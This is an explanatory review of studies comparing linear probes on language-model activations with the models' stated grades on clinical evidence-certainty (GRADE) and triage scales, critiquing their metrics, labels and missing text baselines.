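# Gaps between what language models encode and the grades they state on expert scales

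## What does it mean for a stated grade to differ from what a model encodes?

Experts in many fields grade things on fixed scales. Doctors rate the strength of evidence for a treatment, triage nurses rate the urgency of a patient's case, and teachers mark essays. People now ask large language models for the same grades. A model's *stated grade* is the grade, score or probability it gives in its output. Researchers can also get a grade from the model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. They train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the expert grade from these activations. Several studies report that the probe's predictions are closer to the experts' grades than the model's stated grades are.

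In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) compared models' stated grades with probe predictions on a collection of clinical claims. One of these claims, that screening for syphilis during pregnancy is worthwhile, has a reference grade of "high", the top of four levels. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model asked to grade the evidence for this claim answers "low", while a probe on the same model's activations gives "high" a probability of 0.7. This single case would tell us little, since the model's answer may be a chance error and the probe may be right by chance. The *internal-output gap* is therefore measured over many cases, as how well the probe predicts the expert grades minus how well the stated grades match them.

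### What the experts' scales measure

The four levels come from GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has adopted it. Reviewers rate their certainty about each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low, and check for five problems: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Under the rules in *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a series in The BMJ, randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies of interventions start at low. Reviewers can then lower the rating by one or two levels for each problem, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*. For example, a body of randomised trials that loses one level for risk of bias and another for imprecision ends at low. Reviewers may also raise the rating for well-conducted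 non-randomised studies if the effect they find is large enough.

A triage scale does a similar job for patients. A simple one might have four levels (emergency, urgent, semi-urgent, routine) and require a doctor to see anyone in the top two within the hour.

Both scales are ordinal, meaning that they fix only the order of the grades. High certainty is above moderate and moderate is above low, but the scale has no unit of certainty that makes those two steps equal. On the triage scale, the step from emergency to urgent may represent a difference of minutes, while the step from semi-urgent to routine may represent a difference of days.

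Expert grades also depend on convention. NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, which is Australian government guidance, starts non-randomised trials at high, while *Core GRADE 4* starts non-randomised studies of interventions at low. The same study can therefore start two levels apart depending on which guidance the reviewer follows. Merging scales adds more such choices. Tayebi Arasteh mapped the grades of several American bodies onto the four levels. In that mapping, a recommendation *against* a service is "very low" if it comes from the US Preventive Services Task Force, but "high" if it comes from the Community Preventive Services Task Force with strong evidence. If a prompt lists four levels without specifying a rulebook, a model can judge the evidence correctly and still miss the expert's grade because it applies a different convention.

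### How a model produces a stated grade

The prompt contains the claim, the permitted answers and an instruction to rate the evidence. Software splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector. Each layer then updates every vector using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the prompt's last position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

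The model's probabilities for the possible grades form the *score distribution*. For example, it might put 0.41 on "moderate", 0.39 on "high" and the rest on lower grades. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would then output "moderate", and the output wouldn't show that "high" was almost as probable. If the model writes reasoning first, it generates each token of that reasoning the same way, and the grade then depends on the reasoning too.

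In the last step, a parser, which is a short program, looks for the grade in the output. Tayebi Arasteh's parser checks for "very low" before "low", because otherwise it would count every "very low" as "low". It counts a response with no recognisable grade as an error. A stated grade can therefore go wrong at several points that have little to do with medicine. For example, the model may be biased towards one word or fail to follow the requested format.

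### How a probe is built

To build a probe, a researcher needs claims already labelled with an expert grade. The researcher runs each claim through the model, keeping the model's weights fixed, and saves one vector from one layer and one token. Tayebi Arasteh uses the claim's final token, because the model hasn't processed the whole claim before then. The vector typically has around four thousand entries in a model of about seven billion parameters.

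The next step is a logistic fit. For a two-way label such as "well supported or not", the probe computes

$$p(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}$ a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ a constant. Fitting adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the positive training cases and low for the negative ones. With four grades the probe has four sets of weights and returns four probabilities. To get a single number that respects the order, Tayebi Arasteh gives the grades ranks from one to four and takes the average rank, weighted by those probabilities. If the probe puts 0.7 on high (rank 4), 0.2 on moderate and 0.1 on low, the score is 3.6.

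A probe with thousands of weights can fit accidents of its training data, so it should be judged on cases outside that data. Tayebi Arasteh fitted probes on 14,425 graded claims, used another 3,093 to choose the best layer for each model, and measured performance on a final 3,093.

A probe's performance can depend a good deal on which token it reads. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a small open model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had answered trivia questions correctly. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a probe on the last token of the response scored 0.71. A probe on the words that gave the answer ("Hartford", in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut) scored 0.85. Other researchers avoid the choice by pooling the activations of the whole text.

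A property is *recoverable* when a probe predicts it above chance. This alone does not show that the model knows or uses the property, since the probe may be picking up clues in the wording of the claim. The probe also has an advantage because it learns the boundaries between the scale's grades from thousands of expert labels, whereas the model is given an instruction and at most a few examples (eight in Tayebi Arasteh's study).

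### Discrimination and calibration

"Closer to the experts" can mean two different things. One is *discrimination*, the ability to put cases in the right order. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. The same measure applies to any pair of classes, such as urgent and non-urgent patients. For a scale with four grades, researchers compute an AUROC for each grade against the other three and average the results.

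*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the cases given 70%, about 70% should turn out positive. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins by their probability and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ the total, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ the average probability stated in the bin, and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of the bin's cases that turned out positive.

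A hypothetical triage grader shows how much a stated grade can differ from what a model encodes. The grader places all twelve of its patients one level too high. It also gives a probability that each patient is at least urgent: 0 for those it calls routine, 0.2 for semi-urgent, 0.9 for urgent and 1 for emergency.

| Experts' level | Patients | Grader's level | Grader's probability of "at least urgent" | Share who were |
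|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4 | Semi-urgent | 0.2 | 0 |
| Semi-urgent | 4 | Urgent | 0.9 | 0 |
| Urgent | 4 | Emergency | 1.0 | 1 |

Four patients are truly urgent and eight are not, which makes 32 pairs of one urgent and one non-urgent patient. The urgent patient has the higher probability in every pair, so AUROC is a perfect 1. The calibration error is (0.2 + 0.9 + 0) / 3, or about 0.37. Without the one-level shift, it would have been 0.10. The grader matches the experts' exact level for none of the twelve patients, which is worse than random guessing.

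A hospital that only wanted to know whom to treat first could use this grader unchanged. But under the one-hour rule, it would send doctors rushing to eight patients when only four needed them. By contrast, a grader that gave all twelve patients a probability of one third would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so it couldn't help the hospital choose whom to treat first.

Real models misplace cut-offs in this way. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, put two-way questions to several language models whose answers tended to lean towards one option. Moving the cut-off so that half the predictions fell on each side raised average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%, with no change to the models. AUROC would have stayed the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Exact-match accuracy counts every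 answer that a misplaced cut-off puts in the wrong grade as an error. A probe rarely misplaces its cut-offs, because it learns them from its labels. A gap in exact-match accuracy may therefore come from a shifted scale, a real failure to tell cases apart, or both.

### Truth, support and the model's own accuracy

A probe predicts whatever its labels record, and studies have labelled three different things: whether a claim is true, how well it is supported, and whether the model's own answer is right. All three are sometimes called "confidence".

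The strength of the evidence for a claim usually matches whether the claim is true, but not always. The World Health Organization advocated locked boxes for storing pesticides in farming areas, where self-poisoning is common. A trial covering more than 53,000 households in rural Sri Lanka later found 293 poisonings per 100,000 people with the boxes and 318 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Tayebi Arasteh labels this entry false but high on evidence, the grade the practice seemed to deserve before the trial. Another entry, on statins for preventing cardiovascular disease in adults aged 40 to 75 with risk factors, is labeled true but low on evidence. A perfect truth detector used to grade evidence would therefore be wrong on both entries.

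How likely a model's answer is to be right depends on the model as well as the claim. In the syphilis example, the model answered "low" where the experts had "high", so its answer counts as incorrect, although the claim is true and well supported. A second model that answered "high" would be marked correct on the same evidence. Sarfati and colleagues use labels of this kind to train probes that estimate whether a model's own forecast will prove correct. A model can also be rightly 95% sure that the evidence for a claim rates "very low". So a probe's success at catching a model's errors doesn't show that it can grade evidence, and a probe that grades evidence well may not help catch errors.

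### History: truth probes, 2022 to 2024

The work on expert scales grew out of earlier research on truth and falsehood, most of it on models now several generations old. In 2022 Burns and colleagues found a truth direction in activations without using any labels. They paired each question with each of its two possible answers, then searched for a probe whose two probabilities summed to one and stayed away from one half. It was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after the cut-off correction. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labels and tested their classifier on topics absent from its training. It told true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model, while asking directly without examples reached at most 52%. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*,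 used simple, uncontroversial statements and found the direction by subtracting the average activation of the false ones from that of the true ones. Adding this vector while a Llama 2 model ran (known as *steering*) made it more likely to label false statements as true. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues studied models' own errors. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick one, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer. However, their probes generalised poorly between tasks that call for different skills. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, used a one-layer toy model to show how such a direction could form because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so separating true from false helps to predict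 the text that follows. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, object that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge, whether or not the output is true. Nearly all of this research sorted statements or answers into two classes, and Tayebi Arasteh's clinical study extends the question to a scale with four.

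## Do models encode the strength of medical evidence better than they state it?

In the clinical study by Tayebi Arasteh, probes ranked medical claims roughly in order of their evidence grades, while the grades the same models stated bore almost no relation to that order. The study covers 22 open-weight language models (models whose weights anyone can download), with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. It is good evidence that a trained probe ranks these claims better than a model's own answers do. It only weakly supports the conclusion that models encode the strength of medical evidence, because a program that only counts words ranks the claims better than the probes do, and almost all of the evidence grades come from software instead of a panel of experts.

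### Claims, probes and stated grades

The collection holds 45,134 clinical claims, of which 20,611 have a grade. Four sources supply the graded claims:

| Source | Graded claims | What sets the grade | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | Rank of an automated risk-of-bias score | 22 |
| Medical reversals (practices that a later trial overturned) | 395 | Grade the practice seemed to deserve before the trial | 130 |
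| Community Preventive Services Task Force | 224 | Panel's finding | 15 |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | Panel's letter grade | 9 |

Of the 22 models, twelve are general-purpose, six have extra medical training and four have training in step-by-step reasoning. The probes reached a median AUROC of 71.8%, where 50% is guessing, with a narrow range of 69.5% to 75.7%. They picked the exact grade for a median of 47.0% of claims. The median rank correlation between the probe's score and the grade was 0.37, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. When Tayebi Arasteh shuffled the labels before fitting, the median AUROC fell to 44.8%, so the probes had learned something real about the labels.

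The stated grades did much worse than the probes. Without examples in the prompt ("zero-shot"), their median accuracy was 22.2% and their median rank correlation was −0.03. With eight graded examples ("few-shot"), these were 21.8% and 0.08. Individual models varied a lot. Meditron-7B, a medical model, was right 38.8% of the time zero-shot, while Med42-70B, a medical model ten times its size, was right 11.7% of the time. On average, the probes were more accurate than the stated grades by 25.4 percentage points zero-shot and 27.4 few-shot. In the median comparison, only the probe was right on 1,126 claims, and only the stated grade was right on 354.

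Tayebi Arasteh excluded six models from the zero-shot comparison. A model was kept only if at least half of its responses contained a recognisable grade and no single grade made up more than 80% of them. Four of the six Qwen3 models failed this test (those with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 14 billion parameters), as did two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Tayebi Arasteh argues that excluding them makes the measured gap conservative. That is fair for a model that ignored the format, but if a model gave nearly every claim the same grade, the effect of excluding it depends on which grade it gave.

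### Always answering "low" beats most of the probes

Tayebi Arasteh compares all these accuracies with 25%, the score from picking one of the four grades at random. But the 3,093 test claims are spread very unevenly across the grades, with 77 high, 761 moderate, 1,501 low and 754 very low. The table compares the study's medians with the scores of some simple strategies. Those scores are calculated from the counts above and are not results from the paper.

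| Way of grading | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer "high" | 2.5% |
| Stated grade, few-shot (median) | 21.8% |
| Stated grade, zero-shot (median) | 22.2% |
| Always answer "moderate" | 24.6% |
| Guess at random, in the right proportions | 35.6% |
| Probe (median) | 47.0% |
| Always answer "low" | 48.5% |
| Best probe (Qwen3-0.6B) | 53.7% |

A grader that always answered "low" would be right on 1,501 of 3,093 claims (48.5%), which is more accurate than the median probe. Only three of the 22 probes clearly score higher, and two of those are on models that the zero-shot comparison leaves out. The third, on Llama-3.3-70B, reaches 49.1%, which is within its margin of error of the constant answer. The study's filter would also have excluded a model that always answered "low", even though its stated grades would have been more accurate than most of the probes.

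So the 25-point gap in accuracy is weak evidence about what models encode. Part of the gap arises because the probe learns from its training data how common each grade is. The zero-shot prompt doesn't state that three quarters of the claims are graded low or very low, and the eight few-shot examples, two per grade, suggest that all four grades are equally common.

Lenient grading probably explains much of the rest. A model that answered only "moderate" or "high" would usually score between 2.5% and 24.6%, as most of the models did. The results for individual grades fit this explanation. Zero-shot, the stated grade scored about 40 points lower than the probe on both low and very-low claims, but 14 points higher on moderate ones. With examples in the prompt, it scored 25 points lower than the probe on moderate claims and 20 points higher on high ones, as would happen if the models' most common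 answer had shifted from moderate to high. Tayebi Arasteh stresses that the failure is worst for weak evidence, where a reader most needs a warning. That matters in practice, but a model that usually graded generously would produce the same pattern whether or not it could tell strong claims from weak ones.

The stated grades have almost no rank correlation with the labels. Leniency alone would not explain this, because a model that was merely lenient would still show a positive correlation. Either the models can't distinguish these claims when asked, or the labels measure something other than what the models are asked to grade.

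### Where the grades come from

The labels are questionable. Trialstreamer supplies 19,870 of the 20,611 graded claims (96.4%). Its software uses reports of randomised trials to estimate the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by this probability and graded the top quarter "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A fixed cut-off would have put nearly all the trials into one grade, because the software gives most of them good scores.

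A GRADE panel instead rates a whole body of evidence, and risk of bias is only one of the problems it checks for. Suppose a large trial has a precise result and no serious flaws, but half of the trials in the database score slightly better. A GRADE reviewer might well leave the evidence at "high". The study labels it "low" because the trial falls in the middle of the ranking, so it would mark a model wrong for applying GRADE correctly.

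The claims also omit most of what a reviewer would need. One claim from the "very low" band, lightly edited, is "Polished surfaces showed insignificantly higher surface roughness than glazed surfaces". It doesn't state how large the trial was, how it assigned its samples or who measured the roughness. In an expert comment on the EBHC Conference website, the group behind the Core GRADE series lists what a human reviewer has to specify when an AI tool does the rating, including the original question, the source of the baseline risk and the threshold for rating certainty. A model given one sentence and four permitted answers has none of this information, and the format has no option for "can't tell".

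Some medical fields and reporting styles probably go with better-run trials, and a probe can do better than chance by learning which ones. The labels also come from software that processes trial reports, so a probe trained on sentences from those reports may partly be learning to imitate that software.

The "high" grade raises a different problem, since none of its claims come from Trialstreamer. Of the 513 high claims in the whole collection, 395 are medical reversals, which are typically six times as long as a Trialstreamer claim. Many of these reversals should be easy to spot without knowing any medicine. For example, the entry on pesticide boxes in Sri Lanka ends with the sentence "This is a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning." The entry also reports that the boxes failed, so a model could reasonably answer "low", but the study labels the entry "high" and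 would count that answer as an error.

These easy claims probably inflate the probes' overall score. The 71.8% is an average over the four grades, so if the probes identify high-grade claims almost perfectly, the other three grades must average only about 62%. Tayebi Arasteh's own check found a similar median AUROC of 59.9% within a single source, where all claims share a writing style.

### Word counts predict the grades better than activations do

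Tayebi Arasteh tested whether the wording of the claims could explain the probes' success, using a TF-IDF classifier as the text baseline. This classifier represents each claim by its words and character sequences, and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection. It ignores word order beyond short phrases and uses no medical knowledge, but it reached an AUROC of 78.9%, higher than any of the 22 probes.

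In a second test, Tayebi Arasteh gave a new classifier both the activations and the word-based score, to see whether the activations add anything to the words. For all 22 models it did worse than the word-based classifier alone, by 5.6 points on average. The combined classifier could have matched the word-based classifier's 78.9% by ignoring the activations, so its lower score suggests overfitting, meaning that it learned chance patterns in its training data. Overfitting would also explain why most of the probes do worse than a constant answer. The test therefore shows only that these particular probes add nothing to the words, and the activations may still contain more information.

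Two other tests support the same conclusion. In the first, Tayebi Arasteh drew up to 20,000 pairs of claims with different grades and checked how often each score ranked them correctly. The word-based score was 8 to 9 points more accurate than the probe's, whether or not the two claims had similar wording. Nearly identical sentences with different grades would be the best test, because word counts can't separate them, but the collection contains almost none. In the second test, Tayebi Arasteh removed the part of the probe's score that the word-based score could predict. The remaining correlation with the grade was 0.11. The paper describes it as significant in none of the models, which is odd. Chance alone rarely produces a correlation above 0.04 in a sample of 3,093 claims, so the remaining correlation seems small rather than absent.

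The probes scored 11.3 points higher than a classifier that used only a claim's length, density of hedging words and rarity of vocabulary, so they pick up more than these crude features. But their success comes mainly from the words the claims use.

Tayebi Arasteh accepts this but argues that the gap still matters, because it requires only that the signal be recoverable and that the model fail to state it. This is right in practice, since a reader who wants these grades would do better with a classifier than with the model's answer. Tayebi Arasteh proposes using a probe to flag weakly supported claims. But the gap shows little about what the model's activations encode, because it is even wider for the word-based classifier, which doesn't use a language model.

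The words may also explain why probes tended to do worse on larger models. On the Qwen3 models, which share one training recipe, AUROC fell from 75.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4% at 14 billion, then recovered to 72.5% at 32 billion. The fitted line drops by about 2.7 points for each tenfold increase in size. Probes on the reasoning models scored 2.2 points lower than those on the other models, while medical training made no reliable difference. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay close to surface word statistics, which a linear probe picks up easily, and that further training reshapes the activations into a less accessible form. Overfitting is a simpler possible explanation, since larger models generally have longer activation vectors and their probes therefore have more weights to fit on the same number of claims. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.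 The trend also didn't hold for Med42, whose 70-billion-parameter version gave a slightly better probe than the 8-billion one (72.8% against 70.9%).

### Transfer, truth and steering

If models had a general representation of evidence strength, a probe trained on one grading system should work at least partly on another. Tayebi Arasteh used three systems, those of the two task forces and the Trialstreamer bands, and trained probes on two before testing them on the third. The median AUROC was 52.0%, no better than chance. The median for unseen medical topics was a little higher, at 58.0%, but scores ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims all had the same source, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source.

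These failures are weaker evidence against a general representation than they seem. The three systems define strength differently, and the two task forces can give opposite grades to recommendations against a service. Even a perfect representation of evidence strength would transfer badly between conflicting labels. The training data is also very uneven, with only 346 claims from the two task forces combined.

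Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the probes were simply detecting truth. In the full collection, the direction that tracks grade predicted truth well (AUROC 84.2%) because the two labels tend to go together. On a balanced set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, it predicted truth at chance (50.4%) and was at right angles to the truth direction. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that models represent evidence strength separately from truth.

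The balanced set is too artificial to settle whether models represent evidence strength and truth separately. Only two grades had enough claims to keep. Nearly all of the low ones come from Evidence Inference, a collection that pairs each true sentence about a trial with a false one stating the opposite result. These sentences have no evidence grade of their own, and Tayebi Arasteh assigned them "low" by a rule of thumb. The high ones are task-force recommendations and medical reversals. A probe can therefore separate low from high by source alone, and its AUROC on this set was 99.9%, against 71.8% in the main test. The experiment shows only that the style of a source doesn't predict truth when the two are balanced. The right angle between the two directions adds little, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

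As a last control, Tayebi Arasteh steered six models by adding the grade direction to their activations in varying amounts, and measured how the certainty they expressed changed. The grade direction had a larger effect than a random direction in three of the six models, and the average difference was not statistically significant. Since the grade direction mostly tracks vocabulary, there was little reason to expect it to control certainty. The result leaves open whether some other direction would.

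The remaining difference is in ranking. A probe trained on thousands of labels ranks these claims in an order that correlates with the grades at about 0.34 to 0.37, and the models' stated grades do not. Tayebi Arasteh notes that other prompts or light fine-tuning might narrow the difference. Testing whether it reflects a failure to express knowledge would require ratings from real GRADE panels and models that have enough information to rate the claims.

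### Models as GRADE raters

Other researchers have compared stated grades with panels' ratings, though without probes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, Wang and Chen (2025) turned 8,533 abstracts of Cochrane reviews into questions and asked two OpenAI models to answer each question and rate the quality of the evidence. The models saw only the question. GPT-5 matched the review's rating 38.8% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 32.1%, with five possible labels (the four grades plus "missing"). GPT-4o extracted the reference labels from the abstracts, so some may be wrong. Even so, the low score of GPT-5, a frontier model in August 2025, shows that the difficulty isn't confined to small open models.

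Wang and Chen found that stated scores follow the evidence on American Heart Association guidelines. On a scale from 1 to 5, recommendations with the best evidence averaged about 4.1 to 4.2, those with middling evidence about 3.9, and those resting on limited data or expert opinion 3.6 to 3.8. The order is right, but the averages span only roughly half a point. The wording of the recommendations may also help produce this order. One says that a heart scan "is reasonable", the association's phrasing for recommendations of moderate strength, and strong recommendations often have strong evidence. Still, the result contradicts any general claim that stated grades carry no information about evidence strength. The ranking is of some use, although a reader who saw only the absolute scores would think that nearly everything was well supported.

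Models grade evidence much better when they can read the studies. In *GUIDE*, Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps experts write clinical guidelines, and tested it against eye disease guidelines from NICE, which issues national clinical guidance in England. A GPT-4.1 agent working alone matched NICE's certainty ratings 68.8% of the time. Agreement with NICE rose to 86.1% when the system compared two agents' outputs and a specialist settled the differences. Specialists spent about five minutes per clinical question settling them.

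Many of the agent's mistakes concerned risk of bias, where it agreed with NICE on 69.5% of judgements, compared with 82.8% for the full system. To judge whether group assignments were hidden from the people enrolling patients, a reviewer looks for details of the method. The agent often answered "low risk" because the word "sealed" appeared in the report. The specialists noticed that the report didn't include how patients were randomised, and treated the omission as a warning. The agent made this error because it read the evidence badly, so stating its judgement more candidly wouldn't fix it.

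Human raters don't agree perfectly either. *Core GRADE* and similar rulebooks leave room for judgement, and the ratings that feed into a GRADE grade vary between raters. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* reports that published rates of agreement between human reviewers on a trial's overall risk of bias reach about 80%. GPT-4o's agreement rate was clearly below that figure but well above the lowest published rates. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, language models matched Cochrane's overall judgement for 57.5% or 70% of trials, depending on which version of the question they answered. A model that disagrees with a panel's grade a fifth of the time might therefore agree with it as often as a second panel would.

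Stated grades were right about 22% of the time for isolated claims, 39% for clinical questions and 69% when the model had the trials to read. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, labels and grade distributions all differ, but they suggest that missing information could account for a good part of what looks like a failure to state what the model encodes. The newest model with a score here is GPT-5, and later models may do better. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an automated rater that the GRADE Working Group, which maintains the scale, is now building.

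### Do models discount weak evidence?

A model that is poor at naming grades could still treat weak studies with caution. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) tests this with MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares two treatments and asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same under the first. The model can also answer that the effect is uncertain or that the data are insufficient. It receives the studies that the reviewers used, in full where the text is freely available and as abstracts otherwise.

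Of 25 models, DeepSeek V3 agreed with the reviewers most often, on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 agreed on 60.4%. Three clinicians who each answered 20 of the questions, at about ten minutes apiece, averaged 72%. The models' accuracy rose steadily with the GRADE certainty that the reviewers had assigned. It was also higher when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study on its own supported the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. The models did worst when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", which they rarely gave.

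One question concerned a trial in schools during the COVID-19 pandemic that compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for pupils and staff who had been in contact with a case. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide. DeepSeek V3, which had the full article, reported that infection rates did not differ significantly and answered "no difference", without mentioning either problem. None of the 24 models in that analysis gave the reviewers' answer.

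Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism towards low-quality findings. They also tested a prompt that set out a hierarchy of study designs and told the model to grade each study before answering. With this prompt, accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's overall score fell by nearly 20 points.

However, accuracy rises with the certainty of the evidence partly because of how the correct answers are distributed. Reviewers call an effect uncertain mostly when the evidence is very weak, so "uncertain effect" is most often the correct answer on low-certainty questions. A model that avoided that answer would show the same rise in accuracy, even if it had encoded every flaw in the studies. Cochrane's threshold for calling an effect uncertain is also a convention, and the basic prompt doesn't explain it.

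MedEvidence shows that models act as if weak evidence were stronger than it is, which is worrying for anyone who relies on their summaries. It can't show whether the models encode the weakness but leave it out of their answers, because Polzak and colleagues examined only the answers. Researchers could test this by giving a model the underlying trials, training a probe on its activations to predict panels' GRADE ratings, and comparing the probe with a text baseline given the same trials.

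## Do models recognise clinical danger that their answers miss?

Triage gives a cleaner test than evidence grading, because a patient's message can contain everything a physician used to judge it. In March 2026 researchers published a comparison of a probe and a model's answers on 400 such messages. The probe separated dangerous messages from harmless ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's answers caught only 45% of the dangerous ones. The researchers called the difference a 53-point "knowledge-action gap" and tried four ways of changing the model's activations to close it. None corrected more than a quarter of the missed hazards.

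The measurement has several faults, and correcting those that can be corrected shrinks the gap to between a third and a half of its original size. The study also has no text baseline, so it is unclear how much, if any, of the probe's success depends on the language model.

### The messages and the answers

A physician wrote half of the 400 messages as test vignettes. The other half are real, de-identified messages and notes from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Physicians judged 144 messages hazardous and 256 benign. The hazards include anaphylaxis, obstetric emergencies, drug interactions, missed prescriptions and breaches of privacy.

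The main model was Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open-weight model. It was prompted to act as a triage assistant for a care coordinator, decide whether the message contained a hazard requiring action and, if so, recommend a response such as calling 911, contacting a doctor or routine follow-up. A parser searched each free-text answer for phrases like "call 911", "call your doctor" or "same day", and counted any match as a detection. By this count the model caught 65 of the 144 hazards, a *sensitivity* (share of hazards caught) of 0.451, and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign messages.

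The researchers also trained a probe at each of the model's 28 layers to predict the physicians' judgement, and tested each probe on messages it had not been trained on. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982.

### Is the gap 53 points?

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting a sensitivity of 45.1% from an AUROC of 98.2%. These are different quantities, because sensitivity depends on the cut-off and AUROC doesn't. Suppose a model ranked all 400 messages perfectly but recommended action only for the 65 most alarming. Its AUROC would be 1 and its sensitivity 0.451, so the subtraction would show a gap of 55 points even though both figures came from the same ranking.

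The study's appendix allows a better comparison. The best probe classified 385 of the 400 messages correctly (96.25%). Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. The gap in sensitivity is therefore between 44 and 55 points, so the headline figure is about right, provided the parser read the answers correctly.

Often it didn't. The model was addressing a care coordinator, so it tended to write things like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", and the parser was looking for "contact your provider". The list of phrases also lacks "contact doctor", one of the three actions that the prompt itself suggested. When the researchers refined the parser, the number of hazards caught rose from 65 to 105, a sensitivity of 0.729. The gap in sensitivity shrinks to between 17 and 27 points. (The researchers give a revised gap of 25 points, again by subtracting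 from the AUROC.)

The parser may still undercount, because it looks for medical urgency and not all the hazards are medically urgent. Of the 132 hazards in the physician's vignettes, 47 concern missed prescriptions, privacy, or mismatches between a patient's lists of medicines. A sensible reply to a privacy breach need not mention 911 or a same-day appointment. The study breaks down detections by type of hazard only for its second model, Steerling-8B. Under the original parser, that model's answers were counted as detecting 8 of these 47 hazards and about half of the other 85. Some of the apparent misses may be answers that identified the problem but recommended an action the parser doesn't look for.

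### Could the probe be recognising the source?

The physician's vignettes supply 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages supply 188 of the 256 benign cases. A classifier that only distinguished vignettes from real messages would therefore do well.

The classifier's AUROC is about 0.83. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs of one hazard and one benign message. The classifier ranks 24,816 of them correctly because the hazard is a vignette and the benign message is real. In another 11,232 pairs, both messages have the same source, so they tie and each pair counts as half. The classifier ranks the remaining 816 pairs incorrectly.

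$$\frac{24{,}816 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 11{,}232}{36{,}864} \approx 0.83$$

The table compares this classifier with the others. The counts for the probe are limits worked out from its accuracy.

| Way of flagging hazards | Hazards caught (of 144) | False alarms (of 256) | Correct (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag anything | 0 | 0 | 256 |
| Qwen's answers, original parser | 65 | 40 | 281 |
| Flag every physician-written vignette | 132 | 68 | 320 |
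| Best probe | 129 or more | 15 or fewer | 385 |

Flagging every vignette requires no medical judgement, yet it scores better than the model's answers as the original parser read them. The results and appendix don't give the probe's score within either source, which would show how much the probe relies on this shortcut.

Still, the shortcut can't explain all of the probe's success. An AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranked about 680 of the 36,864 pairs wrongly. Even if all those mistakes were among the 8,976 pairs in which both messages are vignettes, the probe would have ranked about 92% of those pairs correctly. The model's answers did far worse on the same vignettes, flagging 47% of the hazardous ones and 32% of the benign ones under the original parser. For real patient messages, the same reasoning guarantees an AUROC of only about 0.7, and only 12 of those messages are hazardous.

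It is harder to rule out that the probe relies on the vignettes' wording. A physician writing about anaphylaxis will use words that aren't needed in a harmless vignette, and a word-counting classifier could learn them. The study has no such text baseline, but its layer-by-layer results hint at how one would perform. At the model's first layer, after little processing, the probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 and classified 95.5% of the messages correctly. Another 23 layers added less than 0.02 to the AUROC. Most of the information the probe needs therefore seems to lie close to the surface of the text, as it did for the clinical claims Tayebi Arasteh studied.

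### Four attempts to correct the answers

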